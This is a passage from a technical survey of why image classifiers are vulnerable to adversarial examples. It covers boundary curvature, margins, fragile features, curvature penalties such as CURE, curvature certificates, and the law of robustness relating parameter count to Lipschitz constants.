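The robust network's boundary can stay so far from the examples because it bends. It has a separate flat face for each negative example, and these faces meet at right angles. No flat boundary that classifies all the examples correctly can have a smallest margin above 1. Robustness in this example therefore requires a bent boundary, the opposite of what the curvature explanation would suggest.

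The general theorem covers examples of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly perpendicular to each other. If there are $m$ of them and neither class is too rare, one vector of length about $\sqrt{d/m}$ flips every training example when the attacker adds it for one class and subtracts it for the other. The robust network would withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. If $p$ is the largest inner product between two examples, in absolute value, the theorem requires

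$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p + 1)}.$$

This limit on the number of examples is severe. With 3,072 inputs, it allows 1,024 examples if they are exactly perpendicular, but fewer than 20 if they are random, because the inner products of random examples typically have a size of 55.

The theorem puts no condition on width. Vardi and colleagues tested this by training networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units on random data, with as many examples as the input dimension $d$. The size of the perturbation needed to flip the examples hardly changed with width. They also trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, far more than the theorem allows, and a single small perturbation still flipped at least 92% of them. These networks had only one hidden layer and were trained for unusually long, to a loss below $10^{-30}$.

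*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to unseen inputs and to training sets of any size, again for any width. It assumes that the data form clusters around nearly perpendicular centres. Training then produces a network that classifies new inputs accurately but is much easier to fool than the best network for the task. The number of clusters still has to be small. The conditions allow at most nine with 3,072 input dimensions, exactly perpendicular centres and noise of length about 1.

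Training sometimes approaches the best possible margin, but it can take extremely long. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a network with two ReLU units, a single input and two training examples, at −1 and +1. The boundary in this problem is a single point, so it has no curvature. Once the network classifies both examples correctly, gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, where the margin is largest, but for almost all starting weights its distance from 0 shrinks only as $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

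### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

If the data hardly vary in some directions, training does little to control how the boundary tilts in those directions. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), by Tanay and Griffin, is about this tilt. Suppose the two classes lie at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$, and $x_2$ is always within 0.04 of zero. The straight line $x_1 = 0$ separates the classes with a margin of 1. The straight line $x_1 + 20x_2 = 0$ classifies the data equally well, but it is only $1/\sqrt{401} \approx 0.05$ from the point $(1, 0)$.

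Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show how ordinary training can produce something similar. They assume that all the data lie in a flat subspace, with $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions perpendicular to it. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a weighted sum of training inputs, so it never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the data. That part keeps its random starting value. If $k$ of the $m$ units are on at an input, the gradient perpendicular to the data has a length of at least

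$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with high probability.

CIFAR-10 images only roughly satisfy the assumption. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 directions account for 95% of their variance. If the images lay entirely in those directions and half the hidden units were active, the perpendicular gradient would have a length of at least 0.48, however wide the network. A large gradient doesn't guarantee a nearby boundary, so they also prove that small adversarial perturbations exist. That proof requires many more perpendicular dimensions than hidden units, and in this example it would apply only to networks with up to about eight hidden units.

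Unlike the curvature account, this one leads to a simple remedy, which is to shrink the leftover random part by starting with smaller weights or penalising large weights during training. Melamed and colleagues prove that both methods make the network more robust to perturbations perpendicular to the data, and their experiments suggest that the effect may extend to deeper networks.

### Shallow dimples

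*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and colleagues, describes a decision boundary that closely follows the image manifold, a low-dimensional surface in the input space on which natural images are assumed to lie. During training, the boundary first moves very close to this manifold, usually quickly. It then more slowly forms shallow bulges that put each training image on the correct side. The shortest path across the boundary therefore leads off the manifold, which would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise rather than features of another class.

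The dimples must bend the boundary, but only slightly. A dimple 0.1 deep and 10 wide (half the typical distance between two CIFAR-10 images) has a curvature of about 0.008, which is a radius of curvature of 125, more than a thousand times the margin. The images are vulnerable because the dimples are shallow, and making them deeper would increase both the margin and the curvature.

Such gentle dimples can't account for the strongest curvature in real networks. If they did, the boundary would bend most in directions along the manifold, which are roughly the directions in which images differ. But Fawzi and colleagues found that differences between images lie mostly outside the most curved directions of LeNet's boundary, even more than random vectors do.

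The 50 perpendicular directions that Paiton and colleagues found around each CIFAR-10 image are also hard to explain with a single tilted or dimpled surface per pair of classes. The boundary's position alone could explain why the shortest perturbation is so short, but not why there are so many others.

### Fragile features

Another possibility is that the fragility comes from the data. Montanari and Wu summarise a 2019 proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that images contain features which help predict the class but change greatly under an imperceptible perturbation. Ordinary training uses these features because they improve accuracy.

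Suppose an input has two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 and matches the class 90% of the time, while the second is +0.05 or −0.05 and always matches it. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a margin of 1 but is 90% accurate, while one that uses only the second is perfectly accurate but has a margin of 0.05. No perfectly accurate classifier can keep every point more than 0.05 from its boundary, whether that boundary is flat or curved, because some points of opposite classes are only 0.1 apart.

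This account makes no prediction about curvature, and Montanari and Wu point out that it is compatible with near-linearity. It does predict that different networks trained on the same data should share adversarial examples, since the fragile features belong to the data. The theorem by Vardi and colleagues also predicts this, but for a different reason. Their perturbation depends only on the training set, so it works on every network that training might produce.

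Training can also combine robust features into fragile ones. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, study data in $k$ clusters with perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt d$. Gradient descent from small initial weights makes each hidden unit's weights an average of several cluster centres, which leaves the network vulnerable to perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. This is also the order of the largest margin that a flat boundary through this data can have. A network that detected each cluster separately could withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. If all the units that favour the same class share the same average, the trained network's boundary is exactly flat wherever the units for both classes are on.

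Li, Pan and colleagues prove that training the same kind of network to identify the individual clusters, and only then combining the clusters into two classes, restores robustness of order $\sqrt d$. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, more detailed labels also made networks more robust, even without adversarial training. Changing the activation function can also help. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) replaces ReLU with a polynomial version, so that the units learn individual cluster centres from the ordinary two-class labels.

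## Does flattening the boundary make a network more robust?

Adversarial training makes boundaries both flatter and farther from the data, so comparing a network before and after it can't show whether the flattening causes the robustness. A more direct test is to reduce curvature deliberately and then attack the network. Networks trained this way are often more robust, but most of the gain seems to come from smaller gradients. These methods also penalise the curvature of the loss or of the scores rather than that of the boundary itself, so the penalised curvature can fall while the boundary keeps its shape.

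### Penalising changes in the gradient

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose quadratic bound linked loss curvature to shorter perturbations, also designed a training penalty called curvature regularisation (CURE). Their target is the sum of the squared eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $H$, the Hessian of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the input. If $z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, this sum equals an average:

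$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Hz \rVert^2.$$

The product $Hz$ is the rate at which the gradient changes along $z$, so two gradients a short step $h$ apart are enough to estimate it:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}.$$

Averaging over many random directions would be slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead use one direction in which they expect high curvature, the sign of the gradient scaled to length one. The penalty is then

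$$L_r = \lVert \nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x) \rVert^2, \qquad z = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla \ell(x))}{\lVert \operatorname{sign}(\nabla \ell(x)) \rVert}.$$

For each training image, the algorithm computes the gradient, takes a step of length $h$ along its sign, computes the gradient again, and adds a multiple of $L_r$ to the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it to conventionally trained networks for 20 passes through the data, raising $h$ from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. It seems more likely that they measured $h$ with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, although they give a range of 0 to 255. On the smaller scale, a step of 1.5 would change each value by about 7/255, close to the 8/255 that their attacks allow. On the larger scale, it would change each value by only 0.03.

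Because $z$ points mostly along the gradient, the penalty mainly measures how quickly the loss steepens toward the boundary rather than how much the boundary curves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report almost identical results when they use the gradient itself as the direction.

A network can also lower the penalty by making its scores less steep. For example, halving the linear score $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ reduces the curvature of its logistic loss at the boundary from 6.25 to 1.56 without moving the boundary.

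The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack that can change each value by up to 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from earlier work.

| Network and training | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard | 94.6% | 0.0% |
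| WideResNet-28-10, CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

CURE achieves most of the robustness of adversarial training and lowers clean accuracy by a similar or larger amount. It needs two gradient computations per training step, whereas adversarial training against a strong attack needs around ten.

A penalty on gradients could make a network look more robust than it is by making gradients uninformative, so that attacks miss adversarial examples that are still nearby. This doesn't seem to have happened here. The WideResNet still had 41.1% accuracy under a 100-step attack and 44.5% under an attack that uses no gradients.

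Croce and Hein later tested both CURE networks with AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Accuracy fell to 33.7% for the ResNet and 38.5% for the WideResNet, 2.6 and 2.9 points below the original figures. A well-known adversarially trained network fell 3.0 points to 44.0%, while several other defences fell more than 30 points.

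A related defence by Chongli Qin and colleagues, which penalises departures from linearity around each image, had 52.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is higher than the adversarially trained network's accuracy, but the penalty may not explain the difference, because the defences in the comparison use different networks and training settings.

### Is it the curvature or the slope?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is a cause of robustness and not a by-product of adversarial training. However, their penalty can reduce the gradient as well as the curvature, and either change could make a network harder to fool. Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two. They divide the largest stretching factor of the Hessian by the length of the gradient, with a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid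 division by zero:

$$\mathcal{C}(x) = \frac{\lVert \nabla^2 \ell(x) \rVert}{\lVert \nabla \ell(x) \rVert + \varepsilon}.$$

Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves this normalised curvature essentially unchanged, so a steep loss can still have low normalised curvature. But multiplying the scores changes it. At the boundary of the linear score above, the loss has a gradient of length 2.5 and a normalised curvature of $6.25/2.5 = 2.5$. Multiplying the score by 10 raises the normalised curvature to 25, although the boundary stays the same straight line.

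To lower this curvature, Srinivas and colleagues start from the chain rule. For a chain of one-dimensional functions $f_1, \ldots, f_L$, applied in that order, it gives

$$\frac{f''}{f'} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{f_i''}{f_i'} \prod_{j<i} f_j'.$$

Each layer contributes its own curvature multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. An activation with low curvature can therefore still bend the output sharply if the earlier layers are steep. Srinivas and colleagues prove a similar upper bound for higher dimensions, with an extra factor for each layer's width that they leave out of their penalty. This factor doesn't imply that wider networks are more curved, because the bound can be far above the actual curvature.

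Their design limits both the curvature and the slopes. The activation is a centred softplus,

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1 + e^{\beta t}}{2},$$

which approaches ReLU for large $\beta$ and the straight line $t/2$ as $\beta$ approaches zero. Training adjusts $\beta$ and penalises large values. Each convolutional or fully connected layer divides its weights by the layer's largest stretching factor, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, can stretch distances by at most a factor $\gamma$, which training also adjusts and penalises.

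Srinivas and colleagues compared this design with a direct penalty on the length of the loss gradient, using ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The gradient and curvature columns show averages over test images, and the last two columns show accuracy under attacks of Euclidean length 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Gradient | Normalised curvature | Clean accuracy | At 0.1 | At 0.2 |
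|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature design | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4% | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature design and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

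The low-curvature design cut the curvature to a quarter of its original value but added only about two points of accuracy under attack, while the gradient penalty roughly halved the gradient and added more than 20. The penalty also reduced the curvature, but by less than the low-curvature design did, so lower curvature can't explain its larger gain.

Training with CURE gives almost the same gradient length and robustness as training with the gradient penalty, even though the curvature is higher with CURE. CURE's benefit in this experiment may therefore come mainly from the smaller gradient.

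Curvature seems to matter once the gradient is small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty gained 2.3 points against perturbations of length 0.1 and 4.6 points at length 0.2. A larger gain at the longer length makes sense, because the effect of the slope grows in proportion to the distance, while the effect of curvature grows with the square of the distance. Srinivas and colleagues tested only short perturbations. The attacks on CURE in the previous table could reach a Euclidean length of 1.7, where curvature may contribute more.

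The preprint of *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) adds results for a stronger attack. Under this attack, accuracy was 22.1% after standard training, 23.7% with the low-curvature design, 50.3% with the gradient penalty and 52.5% with both. Because the ordering is the same under an independent attack, it is less likely that the gradient penalty merely hides gradients. An attack that uses no gradients also succeeded less often against the network with the gradient penalty. The preprint also tests the parts of the low-curvature design separately. The centred softplus alone reduced the curvature to 57, while normalising the weights alone did not reduce it.

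### Can an activation be too gentle?

In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the activation's curvature in adversarially trained networks. One of their activations is the softplus $\sigma_\alpha(t) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1 + e^{\alpha t})$, whose second derivative has a maximum of $\alpha/4$. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and WideResNets on CIFAR-10, and measured accuracy against AutoAttack perturbations of up to 8/255.

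Robust accuracy was highest when the activation function's peak second derivative was between about 4 and 10, and fell on either side. The pattern held for three methods of adversarial training. When the peak was below 15, accuracy depended on it in almost the same way for three families of activation function. Each setting had only one training run.

Yu and colleagues suggest that gentler activations make the network too close to linear. But softplus satisfies

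$$\tfrac{1}{10}\,\sigma_\alpha(10t) = \sigma_{10\alpha}(t),$$

so a network with a gentle activation can compute exactly the same functions as one with an activation ten times sharper, if its weights change to compensate. The best range therefore can't be a property of the functions or their boundaries. It must reflect which weights training reaches from its usual starting values.

### Guarantees from a bound on curvature

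*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, by Singla and Feizi, derives its guaranteed distance, called a certificate, from a limit on the Hessian of the score. Let $x_0$ be an input with $f(x_0) > 0$ and margin $r$. For any number $\eta \ge 0$, consider

$$d(\eta) = \min_x \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2 + \eta f(x)\right].$$

At the nearest boundary point, $f$ is zero and the bracket equals $r^2/2$, so the minimum is at most $r^2/2$. Every $d(\eta)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the margin. A function with many valleys can be hard to minimise, but if no eigenvalue of the Hessian of $f$ is below $-K$ anywhere, the bracket is convex for $\eta \le 1/K$ and standard methods can find its minimum reliably. The certificate uses the $\eta$ in this range that gives the largest lower bound.

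The certificate is exact if the minimising point lies on the boundary, because the method has then found a boundary point and proved that no other is closer. At such a minimum, $x - x_0 = -\eta\nabla f(x)$, so $r = \eta\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$. Combining this with $\eta \le 1/K$ gives the condition

$$\frac{K}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert} \le \frac{1}{r}.$$

The left side is the largest positive boundary curvature that the limit $K$ allows at the nearest point. The true curvature there never exceeds $1/r$, as an earlier section showed. But $K$ has to cover every input and every direction, so it may be much too large for this point.

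For the sphere $f(x) = 4 - \lVert x \rVert^2$ and the input $(1, 0, 0)$, $K$ is 2, the gradient at the nearest boundary point has length 4 and the margin is 1. The condition holds, since $2/4 \le 1$, and the certificate is exactly 1. If the computed limit $K$ were 5 instead of 2, the condition would fail and the certificate would be too small.

Singla and Feizi penalised their computed limit on the network's curvature during training on MNIST. In two-layer networks, this raised the share of test images with an exact certificate from 2.2% to 44.2%, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. In four-layer networks, the share rose from 0.01% to 19.5%, and accuracy fell by three percentage points.

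Larger certificates do not necessarily mean larger margins. In another four-layer network, the penalty raised the average curvature certificate from 0.0045 to 1.05, a factor of more than 200. CROWN, an earlier method that uses slopes instead of curvature, certified an average of 0.195 without the penalty and 0.406 with it. The original margins were therefore far larger than the original curvature certificates, and much of the increase in those certificates must come from a tighter proof.

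Entesari and colleagues worked out when a curvature certificate is larger than one based on the Lipschitz constant. If the score is 1, its gradient has length 1 and its Lipschitz constant is 2, the Lipschitz certificate is 0.5. The curvature certificate has the same formula as the earlier quadratic lower bound, except that $K$ now bounds the Hessian's eigenvalues from both above and below. In this example, it is larger than 0.5 whenever $K$ is below 4.

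On CIFAR-10, Entesari and colleagues certified 49.5% of images at a radius of 0.14 for a convolutional network trained with a curvature penalty. An earlier method based on Lipschitz constants certified 36.3% for the same architecture. The comparison does not isolate the effect of curvature, because the penalty uses a computed upper limit on curvature that depends on the layers' slopes, so it shrinks those too.

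Another comparison uses networks whose layers all have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which at least limits the slope both with and without the curvature penalty. Adding the penalty raised the certified share from 45.0% to 46.6% at radius 0.14 and from 26.5% to 31.6% at radius 0.42, but lowered clean accuracy from 57.2% to 53.2%. As with the low-curvature networks above, the benefit is modest and increases with distance.

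### When a more complex boundary is more robust

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion. It argues that ordinary training produces boundaries too simple to be robust, and that adversarial training produces more complex ones.

In one of their examples, small clusters of data are centred at points with whole-number coordinates. One class lies around $(0,0), (1,1), (2,2), \ldots$ and the other around $(0,1), (1,2), (2,3), \ldots$. The straight line $y = x + \tfrac12$ separates the classes, but it is only 0.35 from every cluster centre. A staircase-shaped boundary halfway between neighbouring centres is 0.5 from each of them.

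When Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on data of this kind, the adversarially trained network had the most complex boundary and the largest margins. The ordinary network had the simplest boundary and the smallest margins, and a network that first learned a separate label for each cluster fell between them on both measures. On another two-dimensional dataset, they trained three ordinary networks, one with 1,000 units per layer, and all three formed much simpler boundaries than a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point.

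The staircase shows how these results can fit with the evidence that adversarial training flattens boundaries. Each cluster centre is closest to the middle of a flat step, while the corners are 0.71 away. The curvature measured at the nearest boundary point would therefore be zero, even though the boundary turns through a right angle at every corner. Rounding the corners slightly would leave the margins of the centres unchanged, but replacing the staircase with a straight line would reduce them.

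This explanation predicts that adversarial training should flatten the boundary mainly near the data. Paiton and colleagues did find the strongest flattening near images. But they didn't show that the boundary becomes more complex elsewhere, so only two-dimensional examples support that part of the explanation. Singla and Feizi, however, found that the scores in their small MNIST networks were still highly curved after adversarial training, even at test images. Their figures are worst cases and depend on the scale of the scores.

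Sanyal and colleagues also judge complexity by eye, not by measuring curvature. They point out that a boundary can look more complicated without coming from a more flexible family of classifiers. In their example, the family containing the staircase has a slightly lower VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) than the family of straight lines.

Their paper also describes a kind of complexity that makes networks less robust, which comes from fitting wrong labels. A classifier that fits every training label gives each mislabelled point the wrong answer, and correctly labelled inputs nearby become easy to push across the boundary. Sanyal and colleagues prove that with enough data, even a small fraction of wrong labels makes every such classifier vulnerable wherever the data are dense.

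In one experiment, 15% of MNIST's training images had random labels. Ordinary training fitted all of them. Adversarial training left 997 training images misclassified, 994 of which had random labels. Leaving such images unfitted should simplify the boundary, but following the gaps between clusters complicates it. Adversarial training can do both, so its overall effect on the boundary's complexity may depend on the data.

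### Flat minima and confident mistakes

Some researchers look for robustness in flat minima, which are parameter settings where small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss. This flatness concerns the weights rather than the boundary, but a network's sensitivity to its weights is linked to its sensitivity to its inputs. Gamba and colleagues use this link to explain why wide networks are smoother. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses a similar link to make explanations of a network's predictions more stable, not to make the predictions themselves robust.

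Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, studied the loss's curvature with respect to the weights $w$ that turn a network's final features $\phi$ into scores. If $\hat y_j$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $j$, their measure of sharpness for one input is

$$\kappa = \lVert w \rVert^2\, \lVert \phi \rVert^2 \sum_j \hat y_j (1 - \hat y_j).$$

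The sum is largest when the network assigns every class the same probability and approaches zero when it assigns nearly all the probability to one class, whether or not that class is correct. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when they are equally probable and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 99%.

Walter and colleagues prove that flatness limits how fast the loss can rise near an input. For a network at a minimum of its loss, a perturbation of length $\delta$ raises the loss by at most a term proportional to $\kappa\delta^2$ plus one proportional to $\delta^3$. The second term doesn't contain $\kappa$, so even perfect flatness guarantees a small rise in loss only within a limited radius.

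They then tracked sharpness during a ten-step attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Sharpness rose as the image approached the boundary, peaked there, and fell almost to zero on the other side, while the loss kept rising. The resulting adversarial examples lay in flat regions where the network misclassified them with high confidence.

In another experiment, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors made the loss flatter around most inputs and kept it nearly constant for longer during an attack, before it rose sharply. But rescaling the scores does not move the boundary, so every margin stayed the same.

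## How many parameters does a robust fit require?

The penalties in the previous section make a network of a given size smoother, but the number of parameters also limits how smooth a network can be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that if a model with $p$ parameters closely fits $n$ noisy labels of $d$-dimensional inputs, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

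$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Fitting $n$ labels usually takes about $n$ parameters, but by this law of robustness, fitting them with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 takes about $nd$. In the curvature explanation, adversarial examples come from excess parameters, whereas under this law, having too few parameters rules out a smooth fit.

### Fitting below the noise

The law concerns real-valued labels $y$ between −1 and 1. Let $g(x)$ be the average label of the input $x$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance of the labels around it. Even $g$, the best possible predictor, has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$. A model whose training error is only $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$ must therefore have memorised some of the noise. Up to constants and logarithms, Bubeck and Sellke show that every such model $f$ satisfies

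$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

with high probability over the choice of training data. The bound covers all functions that the model can represent at once, so no training method can get around it.

For example, suppose the correct labels are 1 and −1, and 5% of them are flipped at random. Then $\sigma^2 = 1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. A perfect fit has $\epsilon = \sigma^2$, so the factor $\epsilon/\sigma$ is 0.44.

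The law also assumes that inputs have a length of about 1. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, CIFAR-10 images are typically a distance of about 14 from the average image, so we divide distances by 14. With 50,000 training images and 3,072 numbers per image, $nd$ is about 154 million. The table gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for three model sizes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Parameters | Parameters per image | Lipschitz constant at least |
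|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 55 |
| 1.5 million | 30 | 10 |
| 154 million | 3,072 | 1 |

These figures show how the bound scales, but they are much larger than what the theorem guarantees. In the conference version, Bubeck and Sellke give explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. With these constants, the guaranteed lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is less than 0.06 for Gaussian data of CIFAR-10's size and 50,000 parameters. This bound is useless in practice because two typical inputs are about 1.4 apart, so any function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4.

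### Why a smooth function cannot follow random labels

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of the input distribution. A distribution satisfies it with constant $c$ if, for every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and every $t \ge 0$,

$$\Pr\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2\exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right).$$

In high dimensions, a smooth function is therefore almost constant over most of the data. With $d = 3072$ and $c = L = 1$, the probability that its value differs from its average by more than 0.1 is less than one in two million. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes all satisfy isoperimetry when suitably scaled.

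Now suppose a coin flip determines whether each label is 1 or −1, and consider one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$. Its average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say from 1. By isoperimetry, the function reaches 1 with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, ignoring constants. About half the examples have this label, and the function has to reach 1 on all of them. The examples are independent, so the probability of a perfect fit is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.

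Training chooses the function after seeing the data, so a bound for one fixed function is not enough. If the model can represent $N$ functions, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, or

$$N e^{-nd/L^2} = \exp\left(\log N - \frac{nd}{L^2}\right).$$

This is tiny unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/\log N}$.

A model with $p$ real-valued parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but nearby parameter values give nearly the same function, so a finite grid of parameter values is enough to approximate them all. If 1,000 values per parameter suffice, the grid gives $N = 1000^p$ functions, and $\log N \approx 6.9p$. Replacing $\log N$ by $p$, up to a logarithmic factor, gives the law.

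For imperfect fits, Bubeck and Sellke replace the condition $f(x_i) = y_i$ with a correlation between $f$ and the label noise. If $z_i = y_i - g(x_i)$ is the noise in label $i$, a training error below $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$ almost always requires the average of $f(x_i)z_i$ to be at least $\epsilon/4$. Isoperimetry makes such a large average improbable for any one smooth function, and the rest of the proof is the same.

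### A model that reaches the bound

Bubeck and Sellke also construct a smooth fit with about $nd$ parameters. They place a bump around each training input:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, h(\lVert x - x_i\rVert),$$

where $h$ falls smoothly from 1 at distance zero to 0 at distance 1. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are almost certainly more than 1 apart, so no bump affects the value at another training input. The Lipschitz constant is of order 1, and storing the inputs and labels takes $n(d+1)$ numbers.

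With fewer parameters, the model can store only a projection of each input onto $p/n$ dimensions. The projection multiplies distances by about $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, so the bumps have to be proportionally narrower and steeper. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 and a model with 1.5 million parameters, the model would store 30 numbers per image, distances would shrink to about a tenth, and the Lipschitz constant would be of order 10, as in the table.

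Compressing a large network afterwards doesn't avoid the limit. If only $s$ of its $p$ weights are nonzero, the law holds with $s$ in place of $p$, apart from a factor logarithmic in $p$.

### Noise, bounded weights and concentrated data

Without label noise, a small model can sometimes fit perfectly and smoothly, as a linear score does when a flat boundary separates the classes with a wide margin. Standard image datasets have fairly few wrong labels, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the part of the task that good models get wrong as noise, an interpretation their theorem doesn't justify. They also note that the law doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level.

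The second assumption is that the weights are not too large. A single real number with unlimited digits could encode an entire dataset, so the number of parameters limits a model's capacity only if their size is limited too. In the precise theorem, $p$ is multiplied by $\log(1 + 60WJ/\epsilon)$, where $W$ is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters and $J$ bounds how fast the function changes with the parameters. This factor stays small if $W$ and $J$ grow no faster than a power of $n$ and $d$.

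Bubeck and Sellke prove that three-layer networks need some such limit. They divide the unit sphere into $2^d$ cells according to the signs of the coordinates. For each of the $2^{2^d}$ ways to label these cells with 1 and −1, they find a function with a Lipschitz constant of order $d^{3/2}$ that matches the labels everywhere except in thin strips along the cell borders. A three-layer network can compute any of these functions, depending on the value of a single adjustable parameter $a$. If there are at most $2^d/100$ random examples, most have a cell to themselves, and some value of $a$ fits at least three quarters of the labels.

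With $d = 50$ and as many examples as this allows, the simple formula with $p = 1$ would require a Lipschitz constant of about 24 million, while $d^{3/2}$ is about 350. The precise theorem still holds because $a$ ranges up to $2^{2^{50}}$, whose logarithm is larger than the number of examples. The network also needs a very complicated activation function, and Bubeck and Sellke did not find a similar counterexample with ReLU.

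The third assumption, isoperimetry, can hold separately within each of several clusters, but natural images vary much less freely than Gaussian noise. Bubeck and Sellke therefore hope that the law also applies to images with a smaller "effective" dimension in place of $d$. If that dimension were 216 for CIFAR-10, the number of directions that account for 95% of its variance, a smooth fit would need about 11 million parameters instead of 154 million.

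For ImageNet, they speculate that robust classifiers need 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas robustly trained networks then had at most about a billion. Their estimate assumes 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. With the usual training set of 1.3 million images, it would be ten times lower. They also cite a direct estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would reduce the requirement to 560 million parameters even with 14 million images. But they warn that data confined to a small region can behave as if it had a higher dimension. The law does not give a reliable parameter target for real images.

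### Two layers with unlimited weights

The law began as a conjecture about networks with one hidden layer, which this literature calls two-layer networks. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that if such a network has $m$ hidden units and fits $n$ random labels, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, however large its weights. A smooth fit would then need about one unit per example. This matches the general law, since each unit has about $d$ parameters. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, a network with 500 units has about 1.5 million parameters, and $\sqrt{n/m} = \sqrt{50{,}000/500}$ is again 10.

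*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proved the conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU and all other continuous piecewise-linear activations. The earlier proof covers the set of allowed parameters with a finite grid, which is impossible if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Shmalo covers the set of smooth functions instead.

The first step is to write a ReLU network as

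$$f(x) = v \cdot x + c + \sum_j \alpha_j \max(0,\; u_j \cdot x - t_j),$$

where each $u_j$ has length 1 and no two terms fold the function along the same hyperplane. Units that share a fold are merged into one term. Now choose a point on fold $j$ that lies on no other fold. Crossing the fold there at a right angle changes the slope by $\alpha_j$. If the function has Lipschitz constant $L$, its slopes on both sides lie between $-L$ and $L$, so

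$$|\alpha_j| \le 2L.$$

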